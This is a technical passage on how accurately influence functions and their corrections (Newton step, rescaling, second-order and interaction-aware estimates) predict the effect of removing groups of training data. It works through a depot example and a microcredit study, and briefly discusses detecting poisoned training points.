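Random groups in a larger model behave much like groups in a mean if there are many more training points than parameters. A random tenth of the data supplies roughly a tenth of the curvature in every direction, so the actual effect of removing it is about 1.11 times the estimate. Koh and colleagues removed at most a quarter of the data, for which the mean formula gives a factor of at most 1.33. The much larger errors they saw must come mainly from groups that supplied a disproportionate amount of the curvature in some direction, as the fifty "escrow" emails do, or from a curved target function.

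### Two groups with the same predicted effect

Differences in the groups' shares can make the ranking wrong even when the groups are the same size. Suppose a least-squares model predicts how many minutes late a delivery will be, with a separate parameter for each of two depots, A and B. Depot A has 100 deliveries in the training data. Four were 10 minutes late, and the other 96 were each 40/96 of a minute (about 25 seconds) early. Depot B has only five deliveries. Four were half a minute late, and one was 2 minutes early. The average lateness at each depot is zero, so training sets both parameters to 0.

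Let the target function be the sum of the two parameters, which is the expected total delay for a customer who orders from both depots. One group is the four late deliveries from A, and the other is the four late deliveries from B. The gradients sum to −40 in A, where the curvature is 100, and to −2 in B, where the curvature is 5, so the predicted effect is −0.4 for both groups.

Without the late deliveries, depot A has 96 deliveries left, which average −0.417, and depot B has one, at −2. The actual effects of removing the late deliveries are therefore −0.417 and −2.0. They differ because the late deliveries supplied 4% of the curvature for depot A's parameter and 80% for depot B's.

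A small change to B's delivery times would turn the tie into a ranking error. If B's late deliveries had been 0.4 minutes late and its early one 1.6 minutes early, the predicted effect of removing the group from B would be −0.32 and the actual effect −1.6. The influence function would then rank the group from A first, although removing the group from B would have almost four times the effect.

A penalty reduces this problem because its curvature remains when the group is removed, so no group can supply all the curvature in any direction. The table shows the original example with a penalty of $\lambda = 5$ on each parameter. The trained parameters are still zero.

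| Penalty | Group | Share of curvature | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Late deliveries from A | 4% | −0.400 | −0.417 |
| None | Late deliveries from B | 80% | −0.400 | −2.000 |
| $\lambda = 5$ | Late deliveries from A | 4% | −0.381 | −0.396 |
| $\lambda = 5$ | Late deliveries from B | 40% | −0.200 | −0.333 |

With the penalty, the influence function ranks the groups correctly, and its estimate for B is too small by a factor of 1.7 instead of 5. This matches the 2019 finding that the correlation generally rose with the strength of the penalty. But the penalty also changes the model. If B's deliveries had really been late on average, a penalty of 5 would have halved the model's estimate for that depot.

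### The bounds of 2019

Koh and colleagues used these observations to prove guarantees for two special cases. Let $c_{\max}$ be the largest curvature that the training points contribute in any direction, excluding the penalty. A group's share $s$ of the curvature is then at most $c_{\max}/(c_{\max} + \lambda)$, so the factor $1/(1-s)$ is at most $1 + c_{\max}/\lambda$.

One case is removing $k$ identical copies of a training point, with the raw score on a test point as the target. The copies supply curvature along a single direction, and their gradients point the same way, so the sum over directions has only one term and nothing can cancel. If $h$ is the leverage of one copy, the Newton estimate is

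$$I_N = \frac{I}{1 - kh},$$

which lies between $I$ and $(1 + c_{\max}/\lambda)\,I$. Each of the fifty "escrow" emails has a leverage of only 0.0145, which looks harmless. Together they hold 73% of the curvature for that weight, and the factor is 3.66. That is exactly the upper limit, since $c_{\max}$ is 2.66 and $\lambda$ is 1.

The other case is the self-loss, the total loss on the removed points. Its predicted effect is $g_W^\top H^{-1} g_W$, so every $a_j$ is a square and cannot be negative. The Newton estimate satisfies

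$$I + E \;\le\; I_N \;\le\; \left(1 + \frac{3c_{\max}}{2\lambda} + \frac{c_{\max}^2}{2\lambda^2}\right) I + E,$$

where $E$ stands for the third-order terms of the loss. On a plot of predicted against actual effects, the groups must therefore lie inside a cone between two straight lines, apart from $E$ and the Newton step's own error. Koh and colleagues show that both of these shrink at least as fast as $1/\lambda^3$ when $\lambda$ grows. The result also explains why earlier researchers who used influence functions to approximate leave-one-out cross-validation got losses that were too low. For self-loss, the influence function needs a new solve for every group anyway, so Koh and colleagues recommend the Newton step for cross-validation.

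The guarantee weakens as the penalty $\lambda$ shrinks relative to $c_{\max}$. If $c_{\max}$ equals $\lambda$, the Newton estimate of the self-loss can be up to 3 times the influence estimate, ignoring $E$. The limit rises to 66 times if $c_{\max}$ is 10 times $\lambda$, and to 5,151 times if it is 100 times $\lambda$. The penalties in the experiments were small compared with $c_{\max}$, so the cones were very wide, yet the groups fell along a narrow curve inside them.

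The term $E$ can matter too. When all fifty "escrow" emails are removed, the predicted change in their total loss is 2.2 and the top of the cone is at 18.5, but the actual change is 31.8. The Newton step also gives 31.8, so the 13.3 above the cone comes entirely from $E$.

A separate bound covers the difference between the Newton step and retraining:

$$|I^* - I_N| \;\le\; \frac{n k^2\, C_f\, C_H\, C_\ell^2}{(c_{\min} + \lambda)^3}.$$

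Here $c_{\min}$ is the smallest curvature the data supply in any direction, $C_f$ limits how fast the target function can change, $C_H$ limits how fast one example's Hessian can change, and $C_\ell$ is the length of the longest training-point gradient. The dog and fish photographs have more features than training points, so $c_{\min}$ is zero and only the penalty keeps the bound finite. Halving the penalty makes the bound eight times larger. This bound cannot explain why the Newton step did so well in practice, and Koh and colleagues relied on their measurements to justify using the step in place of retraining.

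### Two ways to break the ranking

No such cone exists outside the two special cases. Koh and colleagues show this with two constructions of artificial datasets, both of which can be illustrated with the depots.

The *scaling* counterexample works like the groups from A and B. Koh and colleagues placed the training points on the two axes of a plane, with copies of one point from each class on each axis. Each group they removed consisted of some number of copies of a single point. Every predicted effect had the right sign and was too small, as guaranteed for copies. They chose the points' distances from the origin so that the factor $1/(1-kh)$ grew quickly along one axis and slowly along the other. As a result, the groups fell on two separate lines, and a group with a small predicted effect could have a large actual effect.

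The *rotation* counterexample uses groups that change the parameters in several directions at once. If the influence function and the Newton step give parameter changes in different directions, then for any two numbers there is a test point where influence predicts the first and the Newton step gives the second. In the depot example, suppose the target is the parameter for B minus 1.5 times the parameter for A. The influence function predicts that removing all eight late deliveries changes this target by −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, but the actual change is −2.0 + 0.625 = −1.375. The predicted sign is wrong because the B term is too small by a factor of 5, while the A term is nearly right.

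To build a dataset with this property, Koh and colleagues drew 120 points with 60 features from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, one for each class, and used a very weak penalty. They searched all pairs of training points for the 120 pairs where the two estimated changes differed most in direction, then solved for a test point that made the two estimates as unrelated as possible. Some pairs had effects of opposite sign. The result shows only that this can happen, since they chose both the groups and the test point to cause trouble. Each group had only two of the 120 points, a much smaller fraction than the quarter of the data they had removed in the main experiments. But with half as many features as points, the average leverage can be as high as a half, and a pair of points can then hold most of the curvature in some direction.

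### Error rates for logistic regression

The 2019 bounds did not explain why the Newton step is accurate, a question Rubinstein and Hopkins took up in 2026. They object that earlier proofs require the loss to have some minimum upward curvature at all possible parameter values. In logistic regression the curvature shrinks exponentially as the weights grow, so only the penalty can guarantee such a minimum. The penalty that gives the best predictions is usually small, and it gets weaker relative to the data as the dataset grows. With such a penalty, they estimate that the older bounds grow like $k^2 n/d^2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Doubling the data would therefore double the bound, even though the real error shrinks.

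Their own theorem requires the loss to be well behaved only near the end point of the Newton step. If the Hessian stayed constant along the step, the gradient of the remaining loss would be zero at the end point, so any leftover gradient comes from the change in the Hessian. Suppose this leftover gradient is at most $G$ in size, and the remaining loss has a curvature of at least $c$ everywhere within a distance $r$ of the end point. If $G/c$ is smaller than $r$, the loss increases as you move outward from distance $G/c$ to distance $r$, so a minimum of the remaining loss must lie within $G/c$ of the end point. For a convex loss, this minimum is the retrained model.

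In the "escrow" example, the Newton step for removing 49 of the emails moves the weight from 2.82 to 0.20. The step is 2.62 long and the curvature rises by at most 0.194 along it, so the leftover gradient is at most 0.51. The curvature is at least 1.21 within 0.6 of the end point. By the theorem, the retrained weight must therefore lie within 0.42 of the end point, and it is actually 0.21 away. Checking these conditions doesn't require retraining the model, because they involve only the step and the region around it.

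Rubinstein and Hopkins then worked out how large the errors are in a simple setting, a logistic regression on $n$ points whose $d$ features are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. They assume that the best possible weights have a moderate total size and that $d$ and the number of removed points $k$ are both much smaller than $\sqrt n$. The proofs use no penalty. The table gives the distance between the estimated parameters, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

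| Distance between | Random group, on average | Worst possible group |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step and retraining | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^2 + kd)/n^2$ |
| Influence and Newton step | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2} + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ | $(k^2 + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

These are matching upper and lower bounds, so they describe how the errors really grow. For random groups, dividing the second row by the first gives

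$$\sqrt{k/d} + \sqrt{d/k}.$$

This ratio is smallest, at 2, when the group has as many points as the model has parameters. With 100 parameters, it is about 10 for a single point, 2 for a group of 100 and 5 for a group of 2,500. Because the formula omits constants, a ratio near 2 does not show that the Newton step is better, but a large ratio means that the Newton step is much closer to the result of retraining.

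The rates are easier to interpret as fractions of the change itself. A random group moves the parameters by roughly $\sqrt{kd}/n$. Dividing by this, the relative error of the Newton step is about $\sqrt{kd}/n$, and the gap between influence and the Newton step is about

$$\frac{k}{n} + \frac{d}{n}.$$

The first fraction is the share of the data removed, which also determines the error for a mean. The second is the average leverage of a training point. The influence function is therefore inaccurate for random groups if the group is a large part of the data or the model has many parameters per training point. The Newton step corrects most of the error in both cases.

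The advantage is less general for the worst possible groups. When $k$ is much smaller than $d$, the influence error is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/k}$. Once $k$ exceeds $d$, both errors grow at the same rate, like $k^2/n^2$.

### What the 2019 results still leave open

Koh and colleagues called the accuracy of the Newton step a promising lead. The 2026 rates explain that accuracy for one kind of data, but none of the 2019 experiments meets their conditions. The hospital data come closest, with 127 features and a $\sqrt n$ of 141, but the groups ranged from 50 to 5,000 patients. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the rates for random groups hold until $k$ and $d$ reach some constant fraction of $n$. For the worst groups, they expect the Newton step to have an extra error of about $k^2 d^{3/2}/n^3$, because removing a group could shift the parameters towards a remaining point with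 unusually large features, where the Hessian changes quickly.

They support the conjecture for random groups with two experiments in which $d$ exceeds $\sqrt n$. One used 65,536 artificial points with 512 features, and the other used the film reviews. In both, the Newton step was substantially more accurate than the influence function, especially for larger groups.

The rates explain little about ranking, the more surprising part of the 2019 result, because they measure the size of the error in the estimated parameters but not its direction. An error of a given size might shrink every group's estimated effect by the same factor, which would preserve their order, or it might change the sign of some effects.

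Normally distributed features also rule out the groups that cause the worst rankings. Rubinstein and Hopkins' proofs imply that, in their setting, no group of $k$ points can hold more than about $(k+d)/n$ of the curvature in any direction, ignoring logarithmic factors. By contrast, four of the 105 deliveries held 80% of the curvature for depot B. Real data contain rare words, small depots and hospitals with unusual patients, so a theory of group effects on real data has to allow for small groups that hold much of the curvature in some directions.

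One plausible explanation for the good rankings is that the 2019 groups' shares of the curvature were uneven but rose with the predicted effects. Groups with larger predicted effects would then also need larger factors, which would bend the plot without changing the order. The narrow curves that Koh and colleagues saw are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it, and the way the groups were built might also be the cause. Measuring each group's share of the curvature on the original datasets would test the explanation directly.

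When the loss is not convex, as in neural networks, the 2026 theorem still shows that a minimum lies near the end of the Newton step if the theorem's local conditions hold. It does not guarantee that retraining would end in that minimum.

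## Corrections for group estimates

Influence function estimates for groups are inaccurate because they still include the curvature contributed by the removed points and approximate the target function as linear. Several methods each correct one of these errors. They differ in how much computation each new group takes and in whether the estimated effects of single points still add up to the estimated effect of the group.

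### The Newton step and its cost

The Newton step corrects the first error, but it needs a new solve for every group. Rubinstein and Hopkins give this as the reason people rarely use it at scale. The 1,700 groups that Koh and colleagues built for each dataset would take 1,700 solves.

Small groups need less work in least squares and two-class logistic regression, provided the inverse of the full Hessian is available. The gradient of point $i$ is then $r_i x_i$, where $r_i$ is the prediction minus the label (0 or 1 for a classifier). Its second derivative is $w_i x_i x_i^\top$, with $w_i = 1$ for least squares and $w_i = \hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)$ for logistic regression. For a group of $k$ points, let $L$ be the $k \times k$ matrix with entries

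$$L_{ij} = \sqrt{w_i w_j}\; x_i^\top H^{-1} x_j.$$

The diagonal of $L$ holds the leverages $h_i$ of the points. An entry off the diagonal is large when two points supply much of the curvature in the same direction. By a standard matrix identity, the Newton step is

$$\Delta_N = H^{-1}\sum_{i \in W} t_i \sqrt{w_i}\, x_i, \qquad (I - L)\,t = c, \qquad c_i = \frac{r_i}{\sqrt{w_i}}.$$

If every entry of $L$ is zero, then $t = c$ and the formula gives the influence estimate. The system has one equation for each example in the group, so a group of 50 spam emails requires solving 50 equations instead of inverting a new Hessian with thousands of rows. For 5,000 hospital patients with 127 features each, solving with the new Hessian directly takes less computation, because the shortcut would require solving 5,000 equations.

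### Dividing by one minus the leverage

The rescaled influence function, which Rubinstein and Hopkins proposed in 2025, keeps only the diagonal of $L$:

$$\Delta_R = \sum_{i \in W} \frac{H^{-1} g_i}{1 - h_i}.$$

Each term is the Newton step for removing that point alone. An analyst can calculate the rescaled score of every training point once and then estimate any group's effect by adding its members' scores, as with ordinary influence. Finding the leverages takes one extra product with the inverse Hessian for each training point. This extra work was negligible in the experiments, but it could be a burden for a large model because it requires a solve for every training point, which Koh and Liang's ordering avoids.

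Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the rescaled estimates with the results of retraining on five datasets. Each model was a logistic regression with a mild penalty, trained on fixed features.

| Dataset | Question for the model | Training points | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Is this sound natural or artificial? | 1,600 | 512 |
| CatDog | Is this a cat or a dog? | 9,600 | 2,048 |
| AutoTruck | Is this a car or a truck? | 9,600 | 2,048 |
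| Dogfish | Is this a dog or a fish? | 1,800 | 2,048 |
| Enron | Is this email spam? | 4,137 | 3,294 |

All five datasets have few training points per feature, so single points can have high leverage. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed groups of random points, groups of points with similar features, and groups drawn from the points with the largest ordinary influence. For each way of choosing groups, they removed 40 groups, with sizes spread evenly from 0.1% to 5% of the training data. The target functions were the total predicted probability of one class over a set of test points, the total loss on those points, and the loss on the whole training set, including the removed points.

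In nearly every plot, the rescaled estimates are close to the actual effects and the Newton step, while the ordinary influence estimates are usually too small. On the cat and dog data, ordinary influence also ranked groups incorrectly, because the relationship between predicted and actual effects depended on how the groups were chosen. Koh and colleagues had needed artificial data to show such failures. The rescaled estimates remained accurate on the cat and dog data but were visibly off on the sound clips and the smallest samples of film reviews.

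Rubinstein and Hopkins also tested rescaling on poisoned training data. They added a photograph of a car from the test set to the training data with the label "truck", trained the model, and estimated how removing the photograph would change the model's raw score for it. They repeated this with other photographs. The rescaled estimates were much closer to the actual changes than those from ordinary influence, which were too small because ordinary influence gives a point with a leverage of 0.8, for example, only a fifth of its Newton step. An attacker could therefore plant a point that would appear harmless in a check based on ordinary influence. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not claim that rescaling is a secure defence against poisoning in general.

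Rescaling also offers an explanation for the 2019 finding that ordinary influence ranks groups well but underestimates their effects. If most points have similar leverage, the rescaled estimates are roughly the ordinary ones times a constant larger than 1. This accounts for the part of the error that comes from each point's own leverage, but not for curvature that many points supply together. Removing a random quarter of a dataset with many points per parameter should have about 1.33 times the predicted effect, but each point's leverage is tiny, so rescaling changes almost nothing. For a random 5%, the largest share removed in the 2025 tests, the missing factor would be only 1.05.

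The late deliveries from depots A and B show the same gap. Each delivery from A has a leverage of 0.01, so rescaling changes the estimate for A's four late deliveries from −0.4 to −0.404, against an actual effect of −0.417. Each delivery from B has a leverage of 0.2, so the estimate for B's four becomes −0.5, against an actual effect of −2.0. All sixteen entries of the matrix $L$ for B's four are 0.2, and rescaling uses only the four on the diagonal. In the version where B's late deliveries were 0.4 minutes late, the rescaled estimates are −0.404 for A and −0.400 for B, so A's group still ranks first, although removing B's group has almost four times the effect.

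Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the rescaled estimate is close to the Newton step when no single point has a leverage near 1 and no two points overlap much. Let $\delta$ be the largest overlap between two different points (the largest off-diagonal entry of $L$ over the whole dataset), and let $C_R$ be $1/(1-h)$ for the point with the highest leverage. Their bound covers groups of at most

$$k \le \frac{1}{2\,\delta\, C_R}$$

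points, and within that range the gap grows with $k^2$. For the two depots, $\delta$ is 0.2 and $C_R$ is 1.25, so the theorem covers groups of one or two deliveries. For least squares on independent, normally distributed features, they estimate that the rescaled estimate stays close to the Newton step for groups much smaller than $n/\sqrt d$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 9,600 photographs and 2,048 features that is about 212 photographs. The agreement in the experiments extended to groups of 480, so this limit may be cautious for some real data.

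### A second-order term for the whole group

An earlier correction does use the curvature that the group supplies jointly. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, lower the weight of the group and raise the weight of all other points so that the total stays the same. (Basu and Feizi also worked on the study that found influence functions fragile in deep networks.) They write the best parameters as a series in powers of the weight change, and keep the second power as well as the first. They assume that the third derivatives of the loss are small. If the group is a fraction $p$ of the data and there is no penalty, the estimated change in the parameters after removal is

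$$\Delta_2 = \frac{1-2p}{(1-p)^2}\,\Delta_I \;+\; \frac{1}{(1-p)^2}\,H^{-1}H_W\,\Delta_I,$$

where $\Delta_I = H^{-1}g_W$ is the ordinary influence estimate and $H_W$ is the group's own curvature.

In a direction where the group supplies a share $s$ of the curvature, the second-order correction multiplies the influence estimate by $(1-2p+s)/(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the group's share of the data. The Newton step multiplies it by $1/(1-s)$. The first factor is tangent to the second at $s = p$, so the two agree there, and the second-order factor is smaller everywhere else. The table compares them for a group that makes up 10% of the data.

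| Share of curvature | Second-order factor | Newton factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| 80% | 1.98 | 5 |
| 99% | 2.21 | 100 |

The correction is therefore exact for a mean, and it works well for a large random group in a model with many data points per parameter, where rescaling fails. It gives −0.417 for A's late deliveries, which is correct to three decimals. For B's late deliveries it gives −0.745, which is better than rescaling but still far from the correct value of −2.0.

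Basu and colleagues tested the method on two logistic regressions, one trained on 10,000 artificial points and the other on the MNIST digits, using a misclassified test point. They removed between 1.6% and 60% of the data, either at random or from a single class. On MNIST, when they removed half the training data, the method's estimates had a Pearson correlation with the retraining results over 55% higher than the first-order estimates did. The gain was almost always more than 40% for random groups larger than 36% of the data, but small random groups barely benefited. For groups from one class, which shift the parameters further in one direction, the gain was at least 15% at every size. The factors that depend on $p$ are the same for all groups of the same size and cannot change a Pearson correlation, so the gains must come from the term with $H_W$.

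On a neural network with two hidden layers, both estimates were too small and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining, though the second-order estimate did slightly better. The derivation assumes that the retrained model is a smooth function of the group's weight, which may not be true for a network with many minima.

The second-order estimate is not additive, because each term in the product of $H_W$ and $g_W$ pairs the curvature of one point with the gradient of another. According to Basu and colleagues, each estimate takes one extra Hessian-vector product. The method also needs $H^{-1}g_W$ for each group, which requires solving a linear system unless the analyst has stored $H^{-1}g_i$ for every training point.

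### Separate weights for parts of a group

A predicted effect near zero can come from members that all matter little or from members with large effects that cancel. Suppose half of a group has a predicted effect of 5 and the other half −5, but these are underestimates by factors of 1.1 and 2. The actual effects are then 5.5 and −10, which add up to −4.5 instead of the predicted 0. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues measured the spread of the members' predicted effects as half their variance. They tested this measure on random groups of 1% of the data, using the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) as the reference in place of retraining. Groups with more spread tended to have larger squared errors, with median Spearman correlations of 0.87 for a logistic regression on Dogfish, 0.70 for a small network on MNIST, and 0.53 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. The correlation weakened for larger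 groups and was below 0.15 for all three models when half the data were removed, so the spread is a useful warning sign only for small groups.

Choi and colleagues then use the structure inside the group to correct the estimate. They sort its members into $m$ clusters with similar gradients and calculate the ordinary influence estimate $\Delta_r$ for each cluster. These estimates still add up to the group's estimate. The correction gives each cluster a weight $\alpha_r$ and chooses the weights that minimise

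$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top (H - H_W)\,\Delta - g_W^\top \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \sum_{r=1}^m \alpha_r \Delta_r.$$

The Newton step minimizes this quadratic function. The search covers only combinations of the cluster estimates, so it has $m$ unknowns instead of one per parameter. For neural networks, $H$ and $H_W$ are Gauss-Newton matrices, with damping in $H$.

With a single cluster, the best weight is $1/(1-\bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the group's share of the curvature along its own estimated parameter change. A single weight can lengthen the estimated change but cannot alter its direction. Suppose we remove the late deliveries from both depots, and the target is the parameter for B minus 1.5 times the parameter for A. The ordinary estimate is 0.2 and the actual effect is −1.375. Here $\bar s$ is only 7.6%, so a single weight gives 0.22, which still has the wrong sign. With one cluster per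 depot, the weights are 1.04 for A and 5 for B, and the estimate is exactly −1.375.

On real data, Choi and colleagues removed 100 random groups from each training set and predicted the change in loss on 100 test examples. The table gives the median $R^2$ of these predictions against the PBRF, a measure that penalises estimates of the wrong size. The last column shows a full correction, which is not restricted to clusters.

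| Model and share removed | Influence | One weight | Two weights | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on Dogfish, 30% | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| Fully connected network on MNIST, 10% | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 | – |

The second weight matters most on Dogfish, where ten weights raise $R^2$ further to 0.983. Even the full correction does not reach an $R^2$ of 1, partly because it still approximates the test loss as linear. A few points can strongly affect the estimates. In one group of 6,000 MNIST digits, the clustering put 5,997 in one cluster and 3 in the other. Across all 100 groups, leaving out the smaller cluster's contribution reduced the median $R^2$ from 0.995 to 0.636.

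These figures are probably better than a test against retraining would give. The damping in the reference for Dogfish adds fifty times as much curvature as the penalty used in training, and heavy damping makes every influence-based estimate more accurate. The groups were also random, which is the easy case, and ordinary influence already ranked them with Spearman correlations of 0.98 or more. Choi and colleagues did not run this comparison on groups of similar points, which can supply most of the curvature in one direction.

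Each new group needs its own clustering, one solve per cluster, and an evaluation of the group's curvature along the resulting directions. Clustering with distances weighted by the inverse Hessian took a median of 59 seconds for 1% of MNIST. Clustering by ordinary distance between gradients took 0.28 seconds and gave nearly the same accuracy. With two clusters, evaluating each removed point's curvature only along its own cluster's direction roughly halved the time for the curvature evaluation. With 30% of MNIST removed, this shortcut gave an $R^2$ of 0.962, slightly below the 0.964 obtained with one weight.

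### Correcting for a curved target

The methods so far improve the estimated parameters. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, instead leave the ordinary estimate $\Delta_I$ in place and follow the target function more closely. Expanding $f$ around the trained parameters to second order gives

$$f(\hat\theta + \Delta) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \nabla f^\top \Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top \nabla^2 f\,\Delta.$$

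Let $u_i = H^{-1}g_i$ be the estimated parameter change from removing point $i$ alone, so that $\Delta_I$ is the sum of the $u_i$ over the group. Substituting $\Delta_I$ for $\Delta$ gives the interaction-aware estimate

$$\sum_{i \in W} \nabla f^\top u_i \;+\; \tfrac12 \sum_{i \in W}\sum_{j \in W} \kappa_{ij}, \qquad \kappa_{ij} = u_i^\top\, \nabla^2 f\; u_j.$$

The first sum is the ordinary group influence. The second has a term for every pair of points, including each point paired with itself.

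When the target curves upward in every direction, $\kappa_{ij}$ is positive if the two points move the parameters in similar directions and negative if they move them in opposite ones. For logistic regression it is a product of three factors:

$$\kappa_{ij} = r_i\, r_j\;\, x_i^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla^2 f\,H^{-1} x_j.$$

Two similar emails with the same label have errors $r_i$ and $r_j$ of the same sign, so $\kappa_{ij}$ is positive. Each can stand in for the other, so removing both does more harm than the sum of their separate effects. If similar emails have different labels, the errors have opposite signs and $\kappa_{ij}$ is negative. Heo and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged $\kappa$ over pairs of classes in three image datasets. The averages were highest within a single class and lowest between classes that look alike.

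The correction matters most when the slope of the target is close to zero. That is likely for the average loss on a test set, because parameters that minimise the training loss also nearly minimise the loss on similar data. Suppose the target is the loss on a test delivery from depot B that arrived exactly on time. The trained parameter is 0, which minimises this loss, so the slope is zero and ordinary influence predicts no effect from removing any group. The interaction-aware estimate for removing B's late deliveries is $\tfrac12 (0.4)^2 = 0.08$, which has the right sign, but the actual increase is $\tfrac12 (2.0)^2 = 2$. The estimated parameter change is too small by a factor of 5, and squaring it makes the estimated increase in loss too small by a factor of 25. For the same test at depot A, the estimate is again 0.08 and the actual increase is 0.087.

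If the target is linear in the parameters, its second derivatives are zero and the interaction term vanishes. Examples are the raw score of a logistic regression and the sum of the two depots' parameters. For these targets the estimate is the ordinary influence, −0.4 for both depots, so the correction cannot fix the wrong sizes and possible ranking errors that Koh and colleagues traced to the changed Hessian.

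Heo and colleagues compared estimates with the results of retraining from scratch in six settings: a logistic regression on MNIST, small fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and two regression datasets (concrete strength and Parkinson's disease symptoms), and a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. For each setting, they built 50 groups by picking a training point at random and adding the points with the most similar model outputs. Each group had 400 points, or 100 for the small concrete dataset. The quantity they estimated was the average loss on held-out data.

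Ordinary influence's rank correlation with retraining ranged from strong on MNIST to near zero in the harder settings. The interaction-aware estimate had the highest Spearman correlation in all six settings, with gains of up to 0.67. Two other attribution methods, TRAK and TracIn, did about as well as ordinary influence when their scores were summed over a group. All groups in a setting had the same size, so size differences could not inflate the correlations, as they may have in 2019. With only 50 groups, small differences in correlation mean little.

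The same comparison tested the second-order term of Basu and colleagues. Adding it to ordinary influence gave unstable results, and adding it to the interaction-aware estimate either changed little or lowered the correlation substantially. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the shape of a network's loss. The target is a smooth function of the parameters, so it can safely be expanded to second order, but the parameters that training reaches may not change smoothly with a group's weight. Their own estimate was also less sensitive to damping, with a nearly constant correlation on MNIST and FashionMNIST as they varied the damping from 0.005 to 0.1.

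For each group, the estimate requires one multiplication by the target's Hessian, which can be computed from the target's own data without inverting a matrix. Heo and colleagues also used the pairwise term to choose fine-tuning data for a Llama language model.

### Comparing the corrections

The table compares the estimates. The depot columns give the estimated change in the sum of the two parameters, a linear target, from removing each depot's late deliveries.

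| Estimate | Depot A | Depot B | Work for each new group | Additive? | Accuracy in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | −0.400 | −0.400 | Add stored scores | Yes | Often ranks well, usually too small |
| Rescaled | −0.404 | −0.500 | Add stored scores | Yes | Close to retraining in most logistic regressions, up to 5% removed |
| Second-order | −0.417 | −0.745 | One solve, one Hessian-vector product | No | Better than influence in logistic regression, poor in networks |
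| One weight | −0.417 | −2.000 | One solve, curvature along one direction | No | $R^2$ of 0.891 on Dogfish, against the PBRF |
| Two weights | −0.417 | −2.000 | Clustering, two solves, curvature along two directions | No | $R^2$ of 0.945 on Dogfish, against the PBRF |
| Interaction-aware | −0.400 | −0.400 | One solve, one product with the target's Hessian | No | Best ranking in six comparisons with retraining |
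| Newton step | −0.417 | −2.000 | One solve with a new Hessian | No | Close to retraining in most logistic regressions |
| Actual effect | −0.417 | −2.000 | Retraining | No | – |

The entries in the last column come from different groups, targets and references, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. A correction to the parameters can also be combined with a correction to the target. For a convex model, the most direct way is to take the Newton step and then calculate the target function at the new parameters. For example, when 10 is removed from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, this gives the exact change in the loss for any test value.

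An analyst with thousands of small groups could score them all with rescaled influence and use the Newton step on the highest-scoring ones. This would miss a group whose members each have low leverage but together supply most of the curvature in some direction. For the fifty "escrow" emails, rescaling changes the predicted drop in the word's weight only from 0.77 to 0.78, although the actual drop is 2.82.

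## Finding the most influential group

The corrections for group estimates all start from a group that somebody has already chosen, such as one hospital's patients or one depot's late deliveries. Often the analyst has no group in mind and wants to know which one matters most. Which 20 of 10,000 training points would change the result furthest if they were missing? For groups of at most $k$ points, the problem is

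$$\max_{|W|\le k}\; f(\hat\theta_{-W}) - f(\hat\theta).$$

Checking the estimate for a chosen group takes one retraining, but finding the most influential group exactly requires comparing every possible group. A dataset of 400 points has about a billion groups of four. At one second per retraining, retraining for all of them would take more than 33 years, as Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) calculate in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*.

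### Sorting instead of searching

Because influence functions predict additive effects, the group of $k$ training points with the largest predicted effect consists of the $k$ points with the highest positive scores. An analyst can find it by computing one score per training point and sorting the scores. To find the smallest group predicted to produce a change of a given size, the analyst adds up scores from the top of the list until the sum reaches that size. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies this procedure to studies of gene activity and warns that the approximation is best for small groups.

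Sorting always finds the group with the largest predicted effect, but the analyst wants the one with the largest actual effect. The high rank correlations reported in 2019 are limited evidence that these groups match, because they summarise up to 1,700 groups per dataset, whereas a search depends on the very top of the ranking. In a linear model, a group's actual effect also grows with its share of the curvature, which the predicted effect ignores. Groups with a large share therefore tend to rank higher by actual effect than by predicted effect, and the most influential group is often one whose effect the formula badly underestimates.

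In the version of the depot example where B's late deliveries were 0.4 minutes late, suppose the analyst wants the four deliveries whose removal would most reduce the sum of the two parameters. Sorting picks A's four late deliveries, but removing B's four would lower the sum almost four times as much.

### Overturning a published finding

Broderick and colleagues use the sort to check whether an economic study's conclusion depends on a handful of observations. One of their examples is a randomised trial of about 16,500 households in Mexico, which gave some of them greater access to microcredit (very small loans). The analysis is a two-parameter regression that compares the average business profit of households with and without the extra access. The estimated effect of access was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88, so the trial found no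 clear effect in either direction.

One household had a predicted effect of 4.95 on this estimate. When Broderick and colleagues removed it and reran the regression, the estimate rose by exactly 4.95, to 0.40. When they removed 15 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, the estimate became 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55. A reader would conclude from that analysis that microcredit raises profits.

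The formula is accurate here because each household contributes a tiny share of the curvature. If the two arms of the trial were about equal in size, a household's two-week profit would have to differ from its arm's average by roughly 40,000 dollars to shift the estimate by 4.95. Such sensitivity can have causes other than extreme values. In a study of cash transfers, also in Mexico, the original researchers had removed the largest values of household spending, yet dropping three more observations made two of the results for better-off households statistically insignificant.

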